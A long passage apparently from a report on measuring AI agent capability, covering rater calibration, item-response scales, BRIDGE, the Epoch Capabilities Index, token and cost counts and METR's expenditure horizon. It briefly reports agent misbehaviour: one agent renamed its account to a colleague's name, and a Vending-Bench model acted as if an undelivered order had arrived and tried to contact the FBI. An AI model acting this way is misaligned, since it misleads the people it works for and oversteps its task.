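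Raters also need reference tasks with measured times, including some long ones. The evaluator can show raters half of these tasks as examples and use the rest as an entry test. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the SWE-bench approach to other programming languages, used similar controls to check the quality of its issues. Its 68 annotators had an hour of training, and two of them labelled each issue independently before agreeing on a final answer. An internal team then checked that the labels for each language were at least 80% accurate.

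Three raters per task is a reasonable minimum, and they should not see each other's answers. If their errors were independent and as large as those of METR's researchers, the geometric mean of their estimates would fall within a factor of 2.2 of the true length for 80% of tasks. Averaging will help less than this in practice, because raters tend to rely on the same clues. If the raters discuss their answers, the evaluator should keep the original estimates, since discussion can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

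Once all the ratings are in, the evaluator should pick a random sample from each range of lengths and time people who don't know the ratings. For each task, the evaluator calculates

log(measured time / estimated time).

The average of these values shows whether the raters were systematically wrong. An average of 0.4, for example, means that tasks take about 1.5 times as long as the raters thought. The spread shows how much individual estimates vary, and a trend from short tasks to long ones shows compression. With errors as large as METR's, timing one person on each of 20 tasks would determine the systematic error to within a factor of about 1.8 either way, which is enough to detect a twofold error but not a 1.5-fold one. When someone works hard on a long task and runs out of time, the time they spent should stay in the check as a lower limit.

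The evaluator should publish these errors with the results and mark which task times people measured and which they estimated. For example, the evaluator could write, "Three engineers estimated each time. On 20 tasks that we then timed, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of three. We timed no task longer than eight hours."

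## Placing tasks relative to one another

An engineer who can't say whether the invoice bug would take two hours or six may still be sure it would take longer than correcting a misspelled label. Relative anchoring builds a scale from such comparisons. People can judge which of two tasks is longer, or the evaluator can infer the comparisons from AI models' passes and failures.

### Asking judges which task is longer

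The evaluator chooses reference tasks with known human times and shows judges the new task beside each one. The judges say which of the two would take longer for a stated kind of person. The Bradley–Terry model then gives every task a positive number, its *strength*. If tasks X and A have strengths *x* and *a*,

chance that a judge calls X longer = *x* / (*x* + *a*),

so the odds are *x* to *a*.

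Suppose reference task A takes one hour and reference task B takes eight. Twelve judges compare each with the invoice bug. Nine say the bug is longer than A, and eight say B is longer than the bug. If A's strength is 1, the bug's must be 3 to match odds of 9 to 3, and B's must be 6 to match odds of 8 to 4. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 that a judge will call B longer than A, or about 10 judges in 12. If only seven judges did so, their answers would not fit well on one scale. With many tasks, the answers never match the model's predictions exactly, so the evaluator chooses the strengths that make the full set of answers most probable.

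A strength of 3 doesn't mean that the bug takes three times as long as A. To get a time, the evaluator has to assume that equal steps in the logarithm of strength are equal steps in the logarithm of time. The bug lies log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the way from A to B, which gives

1 hour × 8^0.61 ≈ 3.6 hours.

Comparing tasks avoids the error that arises when a judge's estimates in hours are consistently too high or too low. An engineer who estimates half the true time for every task still puts the tasks in the right order, and the timed reference tasks can then be used to convert that order into hours. But comparisons don't help if all the judges rely on the same misleading clue, such as the size of the solution.

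The distances also depend on how much the judges disagree. If 11 of 12 judges on a more careful panel said the bug was longer than A, the bug's strength would rise from 3 to 11, although neither task had changed. If all 12 agreed, no finite strength would fit. The reference tasks must therefore be close enough to the new one for judges to differ, and a new panel has to compare the reference tasks again. Twelve judges are too few for a precise answer. A split of nine to three is compatible with true odds from slightly below even to about 11 to 1, so the evaluator needs several reference tasks and many more comparisons.

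### Using models' passes and failures

The Bradley–Terry model is best known from games, and chess players' Elo ratings are a transformed version of the strengths it assigns to players. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, notes that a test can take the place of the opponent. An AI model that solves half the tasks has odds of success of 1 to 1, twice the 1-to-2 odds of a model that solves a third.

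Item response theory treats each task as a separate opponent. Its simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, is

chance of success = σ(θ − *b*),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from METR's horizon curve. A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of the time at a task one unit easier, and 27% of the time at a task one unit harder. Test builders use the same formula for people. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses it to check whether the candidates and questions in its aviation language test fit on one scale.

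METR's horizon formula predicts a task's difficulty from the time it takes humans. The Rasch model estimates difficulty from the results instead, so nobody has to time the task. It also accounts for the ability of the models that tried the task. Suppose six of ten weak models (ability 0) solve one task, and six of ten strong models (ability 2) solve another. Both tasks have a success rate of 60%, but the first has a difficulty of −0.4 and the second 1.6.

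### Linking two suites

The Rasch model depends only on differences, so each suite, fitted separately, has its own arbitrary zero. An evaluator can line up the two scales if some models took both suites. In this invented example, two models did:

| | Ability on the software suite | Ability on the hacking suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Model N | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

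The average difference is 1.5, so the evaluator adds 1.5 to every position on the hacking scale. A hacking task at 0.8 moves to 2.3, slightly above Model N's ability of 2.0 on the software scale, and the formula predicts that N will solve it about 43% of the time. If different models took the two suites, shared tasks can link them equally well. Evaluators usually put all the results in one table and fit everything at once, which links the suites automatically.

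Two suites with no models or tasks in common cannot be linked this way. The link would also be wrong if both shared models were unusually good at hacking, because every hacking task would then look too easy next to the software tasks. The choice of models wouldn't matter if the difficulty estimates had a property called *invariance*. Stata, the maker of a statistics program, defines this as a task's estimated difficulty being the same, apart from sampling error, whichever test takers supplied the data. The definition assumes that the statistical model fits exactly, which is unlikely when different companies train their AI models for different strengths. An evaluator should therefore link suites through many models from several developers.

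### BRIDGE: from models' results to human hours

A scale fitted to passes and failures is not measured in hours. BRIDGE, the method that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, converts its scale to hours afterwards, using some tasks with known human times. Tying an abstract scale to an outside measure is an older idea than AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, which does this for reading ability.

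Liu and colleagues combined models' results on METR's 170 tasks with results from SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, GDPval and 38 machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench. For GDPval, a collection of work from 44 occupations, Gemini 3 Pro judged the answers. Each MLE-bench competition counted as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal. Where METR had run a model several times on a task, Liu and colleagues recorded a success if at least half the runs succeeded. They had results for 51% of the model-task pairs.

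They then fitted the two-parameter version of item response theory,

chance of success = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where *a* is the task's *discrimination*, which describes how sharply success rises with ability. A task with a high *a* separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones, while a task with an *a* of zero gives no information about ability.

To convert difficulty into time, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's tasks:

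log(human time) = intercept + slope × *b*.

The line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. Suppose 30-minute tasks have a difficulty of 1 on the line, and the invoice bug has a difficulty of 3, estimated from models' results. The predicted time for a human to fix the bug is then 30 × 2.26², or about 2 hours 33 minutes, although nobody has timed the repair.

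Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used. On SWE-bench Verified, the median prediction rose from each time band to the next, and the predictions matched the bands better than predictions from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time, but the R² was only 0.45. The R² could be this low, even with few misses, if the challenges' times were fairly close together or if the misses were large.

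The match between BRIDGE's predictions and first-solve times on Cybench is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Liu and colleagues calibrated BRIDGE on the times of METR's contractors, who would probably need much longer than the fastest team in a contest, so accurate predictions should have been well above the first-solve times. BRIDGE may therefore underestimate how long hacking challenges take ordinary professionals.

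Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench challenge that no model solved, because they could not reliably estimate its difficulty. If every model fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for the best model, but not by how much. BRIDGE therefore can't replace timing people on the tasks that evaluators most need for testing the next generation of models.

Missing results are a smaller problem, at least when they are missing at random. Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of their data and refitted their statistical model. The rank correlation between the new and original estimates was 0.94 for difficulty and 0.98 for the AI models' abilities. Real gaps are not random, though, because evaluators seldom run old models on new and expensive benchmarks.

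BRIDGE also gives each model a time horizon, which is the human completion time that corresponds to the model's ability. The horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run trend. METR's tasks were part of the fit and METR's contractors supplied the human completion times, so this agreement is not the independent validation that Liu and colleagues call it. It does show that the trend stays roughly the same when four other benchmarks are added.

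The estimates agree less well on how long the horizons are. Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and put the best model's horizon at about two hours. AXRP reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes.

The direction of the calibration could explain much of this gap. BRIDGE predicts time from difficulty, and such predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do. METR's curve goes the other way, from time to success. With an R² of 0.81, BRIDGE's line for log time is 0.81 times as steep as the line METR's approach would imply. If the average task took five minutes, a horizon of 290 minutes, or 58 times the average, would shrink to

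5 × 58^0.81 ≈ 134 minutes.

An evaluator who wants horizons comparable with METR's should therefore fit difficulty as a function of human time and then read the curve backwards.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no human anchor at all. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the models that took several of them as links. The formula resembles BRIDGE's, but with whole benchmarks in place of tasks:

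score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's questions are close together in difficulty.

Multiplying every *C* and *D* by ten and dividing every α by ten would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would adding 100 to every *C* and *D*. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record is 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. That score is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but this doesn't mean Fable is 16% more capable, because the percentage depends on where the zero is. It would be quite different on Ho and colleagues' original scale, where GPT-5 is at about 2.6.

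An ECI value becomes more concrete when it is turned back into benchmark scores. These are some of the results that Epoch AI has published:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
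| o3 (high) | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

The ECI can compare Llama 2 with GPT-5 directly, which no benchmark in the table could do. It takes little work to produce, because most of the scores already exist and nobody has to be timed. However, an evaluator can use it to say that GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not what work GPT-5 can do that Sonnet could not.

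Models with similar ECIs can also differ widely on individual benchmarks. Falcon-40B and a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, both have an ECI of about 104, but Falcon scores 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scores 66%. ECI differences of a fraction of a point mean very little. GPT-5's high setting has a slightly lower ECI (149.6) than its medium setting, even though the high setting scored better on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath.

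Ho and colleagues' statistical model underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated that of several Claude models on GeoBench, a visual benchmark. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which are more suitable for questions about either domain alone.

Ho and colleagues point out that because the index uses whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Using results on individual questions would solve this problem, but few benchmark developers publish them.

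An evaluator can still use an unanchored index to test whether progress has sped up, because the ratio of two growth rates doesn't depend on the unit. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. But their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. METR made a similar calculation with Anthropic's own index, the AECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cautioned that the cause of the acceleration was uncertain.

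### Converting the index into hours

Ho and colleagues tried to restore the human meaning by comparing capabilities with METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. The resulting formula is

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

which gives minutes. It comes fairly close for the models of the time:

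| Model | *C* | Converted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 59 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 110 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 137 min |

Charts of the two measures look so different because, under the formula, adding a fixed amount to *C* multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. When the index grows linearly, the horizon in hours therefore grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues estimated that the index grows by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months.

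For the same reason, small errors in capability become large errors in time. An error of 0.1 in *C* changes the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues predicted a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and converted it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4 and 2,800 hours for 4.5. The 17 weeks therefore seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, which would make the forecast a year or more of full-time work. In that case, anyone who read them as 40-hour weeks, to match METR's working month of 167 hours, would underestimate the horizon about fourfold.

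Conversions can also change when new benchmark results arrive, even if those results are for a different model. In February 2026, a forecaster extended the ECI with four newer benchmarks to predict Claude Opus 4.6's horizon before METR published it. Opus came out well ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ranked as the hardest benchmark in the fit. Google then published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on the puzzles. Including them lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, and Opus fell slightly behind Codex, with a predicted horizon below 11 hours. METR's corrected estimate for Opus was 12 hours.

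The forecaster also had to rely on scores from the companies, which may publish the benchmarks where their models do best. A conversion based on such scores will tend to overestimate a new model's horizon until independent evaluators have added the missing scores.

Extrapolating the conversion is riskier still, because it was fitted to horizons of minutes and hours and is weak evidence about weeks. The 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 units in Ho and colleagues' paper, so Fable 5.2's further 24 points are about one more unit. One unit multiplies the horizon by 40, which would take GPT-5's converted horizon from three hours to about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The November 2026 report relayed by Faisal put the latest models at about one working week. Epoch AI has changed the index since 2025 and METR has changed its tasks, so we can't tell how much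 of the gap comes from the formula.

### What moves the scale

The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and the evaluator has to replace it with a slightly lower one. If α is 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Epoch AI recently adopted a new statistical method for its index, the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that the choice of replacement score still affects the index. This choice will matter more as the best models saturate more benchmarks.

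The shape of the curve matters even for scores in the middle. With the logistic function, going from 27% to 50% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 73%, but another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different gaps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks. Ranks alone therefore give much the same overall picture, and the data give little support for drawing conclusions from the size of a particular gap. The essay also warns against treating the ECI and time horizons as separate confirmation that progress accelerated in 2024, because choosing benchmarks to suit the models of the day could distort both measures in the same way.

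One scale may not be enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. They also found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the individual benchmarks, at 1 to 3% of the cost. An evaluator with a calibrated suite could use the same approach to place a new model with only a few tasks, though agentic suites may need more than ten.

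BRIDGE's most serious weakness for estimating human times is that tasks can be hard for models for reasons that hardly affect people. AI time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, so BRIDGE would predict 80 to 200 minutes for a visual computer-use task that takes a person two minutes. Memorisation causes the opposite error. If the fix for a software bug is in the models' training data, they will pass, and BRIDGE will predict a short human time even if the fix takes an engineer all day.

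The conversion can fail within software too. Difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a model's results can't show where in that range a task belongs.

An evaluator applying BRIDGE to a new kind of task should start by timing people on 10 or 20 of the new tasks, spread over the range of predicted times. If the measured times are all about three times the predictions, a new intercept will correct the predictions. If the errors grow or shrink with task length, the slope is wrong as well, and if they show no pattern, difficulty for AI is a poor guide to human time in that domain. The evaluator should also keep a fixed set of reference tasks, run every new model on them, and report how much the tasks' difficulties change with each refit of the scale.

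## Counting tokens, steps and money

An agent's log already contains the number of steps it took, the tokens it used, how long it ran and what it cost. Evaluators need these figures to set budgets and compare efficiency. The figures are much weaker as measures of a task's difficulty, because they describe one agent's attempt.

### What the counts include

Two evaluators can count the same run very differently. **Tokens** may mean only the text the model writes, or also everything it reads. The difference is large because an agent usually rereads the history of its run at every step. Suppose each step of the invoice repair adds 500 tokens to the history. After *n* steps, the agent has read

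500 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

For the 60 steps in the earlier example, this is about 915,000 tokens, although the history is only 30,000 tokens long. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Agent software that summarises or drops old history prevents this growth, so it changes the token count even when the agent does the same work.

**Running time** includes waiting. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents run their own experiments on training language models. Of about 416 hours of agent time, the agents spent only about 9% reasoning or using tools and 87% waiting for jobs on graphics processors (GPUs). Faster GPUs would have shortened the runs without making the agents better at research. Running time is mainly useful for predicting when a job will finish.

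**Money** measures the model's tokens and everything else the agent uses in a single unit. The experiments in *Athanor* cost about $11,800, with only 9% spent on the model and the rest on GPUs, so a token count would have missed most of the cost. Because prices change, a cost in dollars should be reported with its date.

Costs and times are more informative per success than per attempt. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), five agents wrote tasks for training other models. Under the same time limit, each agent's sessions lasted 41 to 48 minutes on average, but the time per usable task ranged from 202 to 410 minutes, mainly because the agents differed in how many of their tasks passed the checks.

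When the result is fixed, the resources an agent needs to reach it measure its efficiency. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design machine-learning experiments, which the same coding agent then carried out. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Quoting the faster trend without explaining that it measures efficiency in reaching a given result could mislead readers.

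Resource use shows very little about ability unless the result is held fixed. The ten agents in *RSI Arena* (2026) each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The correlation between the GPU-hours they used and people's ratings of the trained models was −0.21, which is compatible with no relationship given only ten agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000.

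### Required and realized length

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the actual length of a run. In their example, repeated failures turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. The run has four times as many steps, but if each step adds 500 tokens to a history that the agent rereads in full every step, the agent would read 15 times as many tokens, 1.6 million instead of about 105,000.

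They also describe a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The log contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the agent's only effects outside itself were the new account name and the message to the wrong person.

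Evaluators can estimate how many tokens a task requires from the successful run that used the fewest. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* does this for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, taking the minimum across all agents. This minimum grows with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The Institute also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted powers imply, so they are too rough for setting a budget.

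The cost of the cheapest successful run has the same weakness as the first-solve time in a hacking contest, since the minimum can only fall as evaluators try more agents. It is also undefined for a task that no agent has solved.

### Different lengths for the same tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) shows how much these counts depend on the agent. The benchmark has 108 tasks that an agent performs on a simulated desktop, such as claiming travel expenses with evidence scattered across emails, bank records and an old report. Some tasks change while the agent is working, such as when an email arrives with different instructions. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. Each task has an average of 27 automatic checks that give partial credit, but it counts as completed only if everything is right.

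These are some of the averages per task from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Agent | Steps | Actions | Tokens written | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 318 | 318 | 151,000 | $36 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | $76 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72 | 20.6% |
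| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 95 | 150 | 37,000 | $26 | 13.0% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 327 | 327 | 71,000 | $2 | 4.6% |

With one action per step, Opus 4.8 took 40% fewer steps than Opus 4.7 but wrote 72% more tokens and cost twice as much. The same tasks therefore became shorter or longer depending on the unit. When the software let Opus 4.8 take several actions before looking at the screen again, its steps fell by almost half while its actions rose two and a half times.

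Token counts are also hard to compare across companies because each developer's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, works differently. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text, an agent that uses it appears to have done 20% more work.

Newer models often write fewer tokens per solved task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found this on four of six benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A "million-token task", if defined by what last year's models used, might therefore take this year's models half a million tokens in one domain and still a million in another.

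Counts of tokens, steps and money are much better for choosing an agent than for measuring a task. Dividing cost by the share of tasks completed gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 with several actions per step, $200 for GPT-5.5 and $50 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax M3 is the cheapest by this measure, but it completed only five of the 108 tasks. These results are already an outdated guide to what agents can do, because OpenAI has reported a far higher score for GPT-6 Astra.

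### Steps, human time and success

*OSWorld 2.0* also tests whether step counts and success correlate with the time a task takes humans. Two annotators timed each task, and the researchers sorted the tasks into three bands. They called a task hard for agents if five models' partial scores averaged below 0.3, and easy if they averaged above 0.7.

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
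|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The agents took more steps on tasks that took humans longer. They averaged 150 steps or fewer on about a fifth of the shortest tasks and on none of the longest. The share of tasks that took 301 to 450 steps rose from 19% among the shortest to 43% among the longest.

Success followed human time less closely. Only 11.1% of the tasks in the shortest band were easy for agents. In some tasks, a pop-up window moves across the screen. A person closes it at once, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot and misses because the window has moved. Such a task is hard for the agent even though it is short for a person and may not take the agent many steps.

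The researchers conclude that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. This seems right for short tasks, but human time was still informative about long ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model shown completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for "hard" and "easy" were arbitrary.

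### Long runs made of simple decisions

A run can use millions of tokens without containing anything difficult. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage. The agent orders products by email, restocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, takes five to ten hours and typically uses about 25 million tokens. That is ten times the 2.5 million tokens the AI Security Institute allowed for each of its hacking tasks, some of which take experts more than eight hours.

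The benchmark's length makes it useful for testing whether an agent stays consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task, working for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and finished with $476. In one run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged.

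Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when the agents' memory window filled up and when the runs went wrong, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history and had to store anything older in notes. Chen and colleagues likewise treat a task's length and the amount of text a model can read at once as separate properties, since software can carry an agent through a long task by summarising the earlier steps.

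The choice of unit affects what the agents have to do. With a limit on messages, an agent that does less each day gets through more simulated days, and one run of OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the successor benchmark, in which every agent has to run the business for a full simulated year.

### How a token budget changes a time horizon

Token counts also affect measurements in human time, because evaluators usually stop an agent when it has used up its token budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit causes more failures on them. Suppose an agent with no limit succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is eight hours. The evaluator sets a limit that affects none of the one-hour successes but stops half of the eight-hour ones. The success rates are now 90% and 40%, and a logistic curve through them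 gives an 80% horizon of just under two hours.

The AI Security Institute found an effect of about this size on its hacking tasks. According to *More compute, more capability*, increasing the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from it. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days instead of 67 to 91. At one doubling every 79 days, the midpoint of the slower range, a year contains 4.6 doublings. A 60% steeper trend adds another 2.8, which is about a sevenfold increase, the same as the rise from two hours to 14. The steeper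 trend is therefore about what we would expect if the larger budget helped the newest models a lot and those from a year earlier hardly at all.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain, however. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The Institute had kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens partly because, with a higher limit, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The low limit delayed saturation, but it also meant that the horizon partly measured how efficiently the models used tokens.

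Without a fixed budget, part of the apparent progress may come from spending more. Ord points out that this happens if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their time horizons. An evaluator can separate the effect of spending from improvements in the models by running old and new models at the same series of budgets.

The budget that matters depends on the benchmark. Evaluators state their limits in tokens, turns or hours, so McFadyen and colleagues converted them all into tokens before testing larger ones:

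| Benchmark | Usual upper limit | Larger limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

Tokens may still matter on the two software benchmarks despite the small gains there, because the usual limits were already generous and the larger ones were at most about twice as high. In the mathematics and general-knowledge tests, the usual limits stopped models well before they reached their best performance.

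Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that beyond some point, starting a new independent attempt helped more than extending the old one. The AI Security Institute notes that too high a limit wastes money on unproductive tokens. A sensible procedure is to raise the budget on a sample of tasks, including the longest, until the success rate levels off or the money runs out. If the success rate is still rising when the money runs out, the measured horizon is a lower bound. Either way, the evaluator should report the budget with the result, for example "an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task".

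### METR's expenditure horizon

A token budget still leaves open how much an agent should be allowed to spend when a person's time costs money too. METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon* in July as a way to compare the two. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement on a problem. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's improvement after spending *x* dollars and *H*(*x*) is the improvement people would achieve for the same amount, the expenditure horizon *E* satisfies

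*A*(*E*) = *H*(*E*).

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had reduced the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of them estimated that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every recent improvement, then corrected its estimates upward by 58% to match the contributors' own. The result was around 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500, so

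*H*(*x*) = *x*/2,500 per cent.

Consider an invented agent that achieves 0.6% for its first $1,000 and gains another 0.2 percentage points each time its spending doubles:

| Spending | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $4,000 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,000, but a company would do better to switch to people well before then. Between $1,000 and $2,000, the agent adds only 0.2 points, while people would add 0.4 for the same money. The best point to switch is about $720, when another dollar buys the same improvement from either. By then the agent has achieved an improvement of about 0.5%, which would have cost about $1,260 in human labour, so the company has saved about $540. METR calls this the *cost saving* and considers it closer to the agent's economic value than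 the expenditure horizon is, but harder to estimate.

METR ran six models on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the results again, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, reducing the training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reduced it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, mostly rejecting changes that fitted the contest's exact target too closely. METR's horizons include the rejected gains.

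The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost of a 1% improvement changes Opus's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The horizon is this sensitive because the agents made most of their progress early and then almost stopped. If human improvements are expensive, people catch up only after the agent's progress has flattened, and the horizon is roughly the agent's total percentage improvement multiplied by the human cost of 1%. If they are cheap, people overtake the agent almost immediately. The $14,400 figure exceeds what METR spent on any run, so it must depend on an assumption about how the agent would have continued.

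The agents' costs were probably higher than necessary. Each agent had continuous access to 32 GPUs, whereas the human contributors had mostly used one, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizons, since the agents had largely stopped improving. More capable models could change them much more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic reports 26% fewer steps for Opus 5 at similar performance.

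Unlike a time horizon, the expenditure horizon makes the budget explicit and measures the size of an improvement instead of recording a pass or fail. But it requires a problem with a numerical goal, fairly steady progress and known human costs, so it would not suit the invoice bug. It also measures only agents working alone, although people using agents might do better than people or agents alone.

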